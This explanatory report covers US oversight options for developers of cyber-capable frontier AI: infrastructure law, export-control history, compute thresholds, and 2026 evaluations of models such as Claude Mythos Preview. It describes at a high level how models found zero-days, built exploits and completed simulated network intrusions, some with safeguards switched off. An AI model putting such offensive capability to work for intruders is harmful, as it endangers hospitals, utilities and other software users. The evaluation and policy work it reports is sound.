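# Government Oversight of Private Developers of Cyber-Capable AI

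## What critical-infrastructure oversight is and how it could apply to AI developers

Critical-infrastructure oversight consists of the laws, agencies and partnerships a government uses to try to keep essential systems running when private companies own most of them. In the United States, it covers systems such as power grids, banks, pipelines, hospitals and water systems. During 2026, debate grew over whether it should also cover the few private companies that build the most capable AI models.

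The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some are cyber-capable, meaning they can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. The most dangerous flaws are zero-days, which have no patch because nobody who could fix them knows about them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says AI models were finding them in single and double digits a year earlier. Cyber capability is dual-use, meaning it can serve both defense and attack. For example, it can help a hospital's security staff find and close holes in their systems, or help an intruder get in.

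Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers can choose its customers, monitor what they do and cut them off. So one company initially decides who may use a tool that can break the software that banks, hospitals and governments rely on. Owners of other dangerous or essential systems have less freedom. A grid operator can't decide alone how well to guard its control room, and a utility needs government approval to start a reactor. Whether AI developers should face comparable government oversight depends partly on what that oversight involves, and most of it is looser than the term "critical-infrastructure oversight" suggests.

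### What the law counts as critical infrastructure

The U.S. Code defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would gravely weaken its security, its economic security, or the health or safety of its people. Congress wrote this definition in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. The word "virtual" leaves room for software and, arguably, for an AI model's weights.

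Presidential directives have divided critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, each with a lead agency called its sector risk management agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists these agencies. The Department of Homeland Security is the sole lead for eight sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste. It co-leads government facilities with the General Services Administration and transportation with the Department of Transportation. The Pentagon leads for the defence industrial base, the Department of Energy for energy, the Treasury for financial services, the Department of Agriculture for food and agriculture, the Department of Health and Human Services for health care, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water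 and wastewater. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, coordinates all sixteen.

AI is not its own critical-infrastructure sector, but the information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers, so AI developers are arguably already part of that sector. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said he expects the government to eventually include at least frontier models, in either a new sector or an existing one. He added that CISA's director can now place individual companies in existing sectors.

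Designation as a critical infrastructure sector chiefly brings an industry help, often free of charge, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence made for the sector. A sector risk management agency convenes the government's side of a partnership, meets the industry's own council, helps write a risk plan for the sector and passes on warnings. It does not give orders in that role, and an agency that also regulates the industry usually keeps the two jobs separate. President Clinton's 1998 directive on critical infrastructure told agencies to avoid new regulation where feasible, and later administrations mostly kept to that model, under which owners remain responsible for the risk to their own assets.

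There is little evidence that voluntary partnership reduces public risk. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 study in which fewer than half of the sectors had strong communities of companies working on the problem. Ten years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures to track whether its efforts worked. A 2011 study that bears more closely on AI found that companies invested in security mainly according to their own costs and benefits, and that many expected the government to cover the wider losses from a terrorist attack on their facilities. An AI developer making the same calculation would count the theft of its weights as a loss, but would have much less reason to count the harm to a hospital attacked with its model.

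The formal arrangements for cooperation between companies and agencies have also been unstable. In March 2025 Homeland Security abolished the legal framework that let them confer in confidence, and with it several advisory bodies, including an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a think-tank brief, recounts that the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began on July 1, 2026, after more than a year with no formal framework. CISA runs it and appoints its members. It has four kinds of council, one of them for cross-sector threats such as zero-days, and CyberScoop reported that the department would exempt key meetings from public transparency laws. Meanwhile, CISA lost about a third of its staff. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had added more than 200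 people and expected over 400 more. Any plan to give CISA new duties towards AI developers has to account for the fact that it is still filling old posts.

Critical infrastructure is also defined broadly. In 2006 an inspector general found that Homeland Security's database of key assets had grown from 160 entries to 77,069 in three years, and included petting zoos and water parks. *Critical Risks*, a 2024 critique from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that the sixteen sectors include casinos, perfume makers and 2.1 million office buildings and shops. Officials defined the sectors broadly because they created them for sharing information, which works better with more members. But if Congress based a regulation on the same definition, it could reach most of the economy. *Critical Risks* favours a short list of systemically important systems instead. Its objection has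 force against any law that adopts all sixteen sectors, but much less against one that names a handful of AI developers based on what their models can do.

### The range of oversight tools

When governments go beyond partnership, they have roughly six tools, listed here from weakest to strongest. The ranking is approximate at the top, because an emergency order can be stricter than a licence but lasts for less time.

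Information sharing is the least demanding form of oversight for a company. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a firm that spots signs of an attack may share them with the government or other firms and is protected from liability if it does. Sharing is voluntary, and there is no penalty for not doing it. The act expires on December 11, 2026. A House-passed defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Congress has previously extended the act through spending bills, and government funding also runs out on December 11. On November 30, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not yet agreed on how to proceed.

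The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, makes incident reporting a duty rather than a choice. The duty arises when the company itself is attacked. Under the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a company must tell CISA within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred, and must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Enforcement is mild and slow. Under the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting*, CISA's director first asks a company that hasn't reported for the information, then issues a subpoena if that fails. Under a further passage of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can sue to enforce the subpoena, and a court can punish the company for contempt if it ignores the subpoena, but not for missing the reporting deadline.

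CIRCIA's reporting requirements are still not in force four years after the law passed. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), which attributes the delays to industry complaints about scope, cost and overlap with other reporting rules. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The proposed version would cover about 316,000 entities, according to a CISA estimate repeated in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A large AI developer could well be one of them if it counts as part of the information technology sector.

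Mandatory security standards go further, because they tell a company what to do before anything goes wrong. The electric grid has the most developed set. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. This leaves the technical drafting to people who know the machinery and the final decision to a public authority. The standards apply at all times to the owners and operators of the high-voltage system, and cover matters including who can access control computers and how often operators must check for security patches. In 2005 Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, which the commission adjusts for inflation.

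The Transportation Security Administration has had the power to regulate pipelines since the Homeland Security Act of 2002, but for years it preferred voluntary standards. In 2021, a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency then issued binding directives that required operators to report cyber incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments. It can fine operators that do not comply. In November 2024, it proposed making the directives a permanent regulation.

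Standards can also disappear when the law behind them expires. CISA ran its own programme to stop terrorists from exploiting the chemical industry, but the programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator's objection blocked the bill, and chemical plants' security measures became voluntary. CISA's budget request for 2026 proposed phasing out the inspectors. Temporary powers over AI could lapse in the same way, even with broad support in Congress.

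Resident examiners give a regulator a continuous view from inside a company, which written standards do not provide. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns full-time teams of examiners to the largest ones, and many examiners have traditionally worked inside the bank. They read internal reports, question managers and test whether controls work in practice. A bank is assigned a team because of its size, even if no one suspects wrongdoing. When examiners find a problem, they usually start by asking the bank privately to fix it. If it does not, the regulator can order changes, fine the bank or remove its officers. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be officials who can see test results and security practices while a model is still in development.

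Under licensing, a company needs the government's approval before it acts. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to operate a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant must show that the plant will be safe, and the commission can later impose fines or suspend or revoke the licence. Many of its safety and reporting requirements were a response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Applied to AI, licensing would mean that a developer could not release a model, or perhaps could not train one above a certain size, without a regulator's approval. A reactor design stays the same for decades, but a model may have a successor within months, so a review as slow as the nuclear one would often end after the model was obsolete.

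Emergency orders let the government act when delay would be dangerous. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order operators to take specified measures. Only cyber intrusions, electromagnetic pulses, geomagnetic storms and physical attacks can justify a declaration. The secretary has full discretion to decide which equipment counts as critical, and must consult Canadian and Mexican authorities, industry bodies and other agencies only as far as is practicable. An order lasts 15 days unless the secretary renews it, and anyone who disobeys faces the same civil penalties that apply to violations of the grid standards. A similar power over AI developers might let an official suspend access to a model for a few weeks while investigators found out what it had done.

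### Protecting AI companies and protecting the public from their models

People who want AI developers treated as critical infrastructure often want either to protect the companies from attack or to protect everyone else from what the models can do. The debate tends to conflate these two aims.

*The Invisible Backbone* makes the fullest case for protecting the companies, and asks the President to designate AI as a critical-infrastructure sector. Only a few firms build the models that other industries depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread through all the software built on it. Adversaries can poison training data, tamper with the supply chain or copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation also points to Mythos Preview as evidence that attackers could exploit hospitals and utilities that are still hurrying to patch their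 systems. Giving Anthropic free threat intelligence and a coordinating council would do little about that danger, because it comes from the model itself.

The legal definition of critical infrastructure fits only one of the aims well, because it is based on the harm that would follow if a system were destroyed or stopped working. That test suits a power station, and perhaps a model that banks and ministries use every day. But a cyber-capable model in hostile hands does damage when it is working properly. Congress could still regulate such a model, but it would need a different legal test, based on what the model enables people to do.

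The tools can be divided in the same way. The table shows how each would affect an AI developer if Congress or an agency applied it as in the examples above.

| Tool | Protecting the developer from attack | Protecting the public from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Brings early warning of intruders | Helps software makers if the developer chooses to pass on flaws that its model finds |
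| Incident reporting | Covers a break-in or the theft of weights | Misses a customer's misuse, since only the victim has an incident to report |
| Security standards | Fit closely: access controls, staff vetting, guarded weights | Keep the model from thieves, but leave the choice of customers to the developer |
| Resident examiners | Can check whether defences work | Can see dangerous test results and access decisions before release |
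| Licensing | Can make good security a condition | Fits closely: no release until a regulator agrees |
| Emergency orders | Can require defensive steps during an attack | Can suspend a model that runs on the developer's servers |

Strong security standards for model weights serve both aims, which makes them the easiest of the six tools to justify. A thief who copies the weights takes a valuable asset from the company and also gains an attack tool, free of any refusals and monitoring the developer had put in place. The lapsed chemical programme is a closer precedent here than the power grid, because its main purpose was to stop outsiders from turning what a plant held into a weapon, and continuity of supply mattered less.

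In other respects, the aims of protecting developers and overseeing their models conflict. Confidentiality helps a partnership to defend companies, because they speak more freely about their weaknesses in closed meetings. But it is poorly suited to judging whether a developer should release a model, because outsiders cannot see what the officials learned or how hard they pressed the company. The same agency would also find it awkward to both protect a company and order it to withdraw a product.

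According to the Congressional Research Service, most developed countries add binding rules to voluntary schemes in certain sectors. They tend to do so where an incident could be catastrophic and alarm the public, such as a nuclear meltdown, a gas pipeline explosion, an airliner crash, or the theft of chemicals for explosives. Voluntary schemes suit contained risks that fall mainly on the company itself, such as a break-in at an AI developer that exposes only its business records. An attack tool that works against software everywhere is much closer to the catastrophic cases, and its victims would mostly be people with no connection to the company that made it.

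All of this assumes that a company controls the model. Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download, guarding them is pointless, and an order to suspend access affects only the developer's own copy. Of the six tools, only licensing lets a government stop publication through its ordinary procedures. Examiners could warn of the danger beforehand, and an emergency order could help only if officials issued it before the weights were public.

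## Controls on dual-use software and AI models before April 2026

The United States was licensing dual-use software decades before AI models could hack. It restricted encryption in the 1990s and tried to restrict hacking tools after 2013. Both sets of rules began with a technical description of the software but came to depend more on who was buying it and why.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

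Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, soldiers, diplomats and spies were almost the only people who had the best methods, so export law classed those methods as munitions and the State Department decided who could export them. According to a 2015 history by the think tank New America, the rules depended on the key's length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1994, any product with a key longer than 40 bits counted as strong, and the department refused most applications to export such software, though it was more lenient with products that protected financial data.

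U.S. officials feared that strong encryption abroad would make it harder to gather intelligence on foreign targets. In 1997 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that the government had set the limit on the strength of exported encryption at whatever the National Security Agency could crack.

The key-length test was easy to apply but gave some odd results. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but restricted the disk. Posting a program online also counted as exporting it. The Justice Department spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann because his email-encryption program, PGP, had reached foreign users, although it had been posted only on American sites.

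Large companies such as Microsoft and Lotus made weaker versions of their products for foreign buyers. Many smaller firms could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weaker one to Americans too. In 1998, during an industry campaign against the rules, the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The evidence that the controls were failing is firmer. A 1999 George Washington University report counted more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or distributed encryption products, and found the products about as good as American ones.

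The controls were also challenged under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favor. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and were a prior restraint, meaning people needed permission before they could speak. The court later withdrew the opinion, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so it did not settle the question. A licence requirement for publishing model weights would probably face a similar challenge. The requirement might survive more easily, because Fletcher's reasoning relied on cryptographers using source code to express ideas to one another, and people do not read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way.

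The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports between 1996 and 2000. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* let companies sell products with keys of any length to private buyers in nearly every country, usually after a technical review. A company could start shipping 30 days after it filed a complete review request, unless officials told it otherwise. Foreign governments could buy widely available retail products, but most other sales to them still needed a licence. Programmers who gave away their source code only had to send the bureau a copy or a web address.

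Limits based on key length were precise, but they could not distinguish a bank's encryption from a criminal's, and a limit based on what the government could crack became outdated as computers improved. But the case against encryption controls applies less strongly to frontier models. Foreign firms could build good encryption from published mathematics, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop. Controls on models could therefore remain effective for longer, if developers keep the weights private.

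### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The next controls after those on encryption concerned software for breaking into devices. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member then controls under its own export laws. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software". It defined this as software designed to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat a device's protections, and then either take or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the products that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

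European Union countries had the controls in force by the start of 2015, according to EFF (2015). That May, the Commerce Department's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, published in the Federal Register, proposed a strict American version. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions, and would have to hand over source code on request. The department would normally refuse a licence for products that contained or supported zero-day exploits. The proposal also covered unpublished vulnerability research and penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a client's network with permission.

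Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* relayed assurances that the controls were not meant to restrict exploit research, but warned that the wording did not clearly protect researchers. Google's Martin and Willis (2015) said the company might need tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and conversations among its engineers in different countries. They argued nobody should need a licence to report a flaw to the company that can fix it. Google had a commercial interest, but academics raised the same problem. In a formal comment, Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording vague and overbroad and predicted it would damage American cyber-defence companies.

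That December, Bratus's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* explained why better drafting might not help. The definition's drafters had tried to describe a technical ability without judging anyone's intentions, but part of the definition depended on changing a program's "standard execution path". The only standard for how a program should run is what its programmers intended, so the definition still depended on intent, in this case that of whoever wrote the vulnerable program. Nobody can reliably work that out from the code. Plenty of ordinary software also changes how other programs run, including the patches that fix security flaws. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), who set the dispute in its historical context, also found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously.

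The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments and dropped the proposal. American negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 and won three changes (Federal Register, 2021). The revised text focused on tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the disclosure exemption, which addressed its main concern. It credited Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure expert, with helping to make the arrangement work better for security researchers.

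The resulting US rule came out in October 2021 and, after a delay reported by Mohawk Global (2022), took effect in March 2022. It lets companies export the tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The main restrictions apply to government buyers in countries of concern, and to many private buyers in some of them, such as China. Exporters also lose the exemption if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. That permission distinguishes a penetration test from a crime, but it cannot be determined from a description of the software.

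The American rule took effect more than eight years after the Wassenaar agreement, and frontier developers replace their models far faster than that. The controls apply to software "specially designed" for use with intrusion software, which arguably excludes a general-purpose model that is good at hacking because it is good at programming.

### AI rules based on training compute

American lawmakers largely avoided these problems of definition by setting thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. From 2023 to 2025, the main federal and state measures on frontier models all used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

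| Measure | Trigger | Main duty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Training above 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Above 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million | Submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
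| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights of models above 10^26 operations | Get a licence to export the weights, with exemptions for close allies | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations, with some duties only for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |
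| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department testing | Still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Above 10^26 operations, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed, with effect from January 2027 |

Biden's order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its abilities, as one that could pose serious security risks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. But officials needed a test they could apply immediately, so the reporting duty used a threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department chose a better test. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Developers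 had to report a model to the government but did not need permission to release it. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Because the duty came from an executive order, he could end it without Congress.

The diffusion rule was better known for limiting exports of AI chips, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time. It exempted open-weight models, much as the 2000 encryption rule had eased controls on published source code. The exemption spared open research, but it also let developers escape the licence requirement by publishing their weights. Two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so it was never really tested. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic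 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), officials said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The department nevertheless appears to have used export law in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models.

California's two bills differ most in developers' liability after a disaster. SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for damages if its carelessness led to catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps SB 1047's compute threshold but mainly requires disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Neither law lets officials stop a model's release, and some members of Congress want to override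 such state laws.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, goes much further. It would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would then test how likely each model was to cause harms, including threats to critical infrastructure as the 2001 law defines it. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary could propose a different threshold, but only Congress could approve it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

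S. 2938 would require developers to take part in the testing and hand over what the department requests, but nothing in the text would stop them from releasing a model that did badly. The bill is therefore weaker than the form of pre-market approval described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warned that testing before release is not enough and should be combined with reporting of harm afterwards, but the bill has no standing system for such reports. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill after the day the senators introduced it.

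When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the six measures in force. No federal law required the developer of such a model to test it or to seek permission before releasing it.

### Models, uses or developers

Compute thresholds assume that the government should regulate models. It could instead regulate what people do with them, or the companies that build them.

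The best argument for regulating models by training compute is that developers can estimate it before they start. Regulators then know which models to watch, and the cost of compliance falls on a few rich companies instead of their customers. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this link can weaken quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such models do better when they have more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

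How to count compute toward a threshold is open to dispute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. A threshold can also cover too much, since ordinary models will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Like the 40-bit limit on encryption, it has to be updated as technology changes, and legislatures are slow to do this.

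Lawmakers could write rules that apply to any model with a specified dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason not to look for the ability, and that experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. This disagreement matters less for hacking than for an ability like deception, because testers can check whether a model finds real software flaws and whether its attacks work. The incentive not to look remains a problem unless someone other than the developer runs the tests.

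Regulating specific uses of AI applies the rules where the harm would occur. A power company knows its own grid, and its regulator can judge whether an AI system is safe to run there without slowing research elsewhere. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* considers this approach and doubts that current infrastructure law can support it. Its main example is a 2023 Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on AI systems that directly manage or operate critical infrastructure. The legal definition of critical infrastructure is so broad that this seemingly narrow bill could have covered driverless taxis, data centres and factory automation. Mercatus also asks whether AI needs special security rules. The attacks it cites, including one that compromised 22 Danish grid operators in 2023, exploited ordinary weaknesses in computer security.

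Use-based rules can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems affecting access to jobs, loans and other services, and concluded that an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media. A more basic weakness for cyber-capable models is that use-based rules bind the hospital or utility that adopts AI, while the dangerous user is an intruder who is already breaking the law. Better defences at the hospital would help, but regulating the hospital's own AI would not restrict the AI an intruder uses.

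Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI developers rather than individual models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where many of a firm's obligations depend on its size because financial products change too quickly for regulators to approve each one. Drug regulators can work product by product, since a maker's later actions do not usually make a finished drug riskier. An AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps modifying its models, and a lapse in its security can suddenly make a model dangerous.

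This approach suits several of the risks of cyber-capable models. A regulator could examine how a company guards its weights, vets its staff and uses powerful models internally before release. The company could report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Small start-ups would be exempt. A large developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly take this approach. They use a model's training compute as a trigger, but reserve some or all of their duties for companies above a certain revenue.

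A law aimed only at large developers is weakest once dangerous abilities spread beyond the biggest spenders, because it would not cover a smaller firm that built a model capable of serious attacks for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. They argue that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. If these abilities do spread, they recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would probably mean giving its defenders frontier models.

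## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and access decided by companies

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought releasing it to the public would be too dangerous. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. No law required anyone outside the company to approve the list of organisations.

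How much power this gave Anthropic depended on what the model could really do and on how soon other developers would match it.

### What Mythos Preview found

At launch, Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic added in a technical post that the model could write attacks for known flaws that many users had yet to patch. More than 99% of the model's discoveries were still unpatched, so the company published details of very few, and outsiders could not check most of the claim.

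Anthropic published firmer figures on May 22 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The report does not describe how each partner checked or graded its findings, though a few gave details. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

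Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. For these, it published the results of each stage of checking.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real, and as severe as estimated | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
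| Patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did nearly all the checking. About nine in ten of the findings they examined were real, which is a good rate for any bug hunter, but the model had overestimated the severity of roughly three in ten of the real flaws. Anthropic projected that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 real high- or critical-severity flaws, assuming the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

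One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack that would let someone forge the certificates a browser relies on, so that a fake bank website would look genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, examined Mythos Preview separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025. That figure is probably based on few tasks, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models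 on Cyber?* lists only eight at expert level in a 70-task version of the test suite.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

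Mythos Preview failed on a range called "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, which AISI received later, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A regulator that tested Mythos Preview only once, in early April, would have underestimated the capabilities of the version Anthropic had under the same name a few weeks later.

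Anthropic's lead was short. On April 30 AISI published results for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs (AISI later put the figure at 3). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on some capture-the-flag tasks, and concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

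OpenAI also had a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduced an AISI chart on which GPT-5.5-Cyber got much further through The Last Ones than older models did on the same budget. The Decoder found it unclear how the model differed from ordinary GPT-5.5. The most likely difference is that it refuses fewer requests, because OpenAI later described the model's successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as a more permissive version of a general model.

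### Attacks on defended networks

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. It had no security staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

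By December AISI had a partial answer from tests of newer models. It had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and had not planted an attack route in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short.

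The models had to recover the stored password data of the main administrator account in the fictional company's research division. They had no login details or hints about method. They studied the network's protocols, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

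Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range's machines had automated protection, but there was no security team or incident responders, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The test shows that a hardened network can fall when nobody is defending it, but not whether it would fall with active defenders.

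*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the firm saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If evasion is improving more slowly than intrusion, round-the-clock monitoring will stay useful longer than most other defences, but small water companies can rarely afford it.

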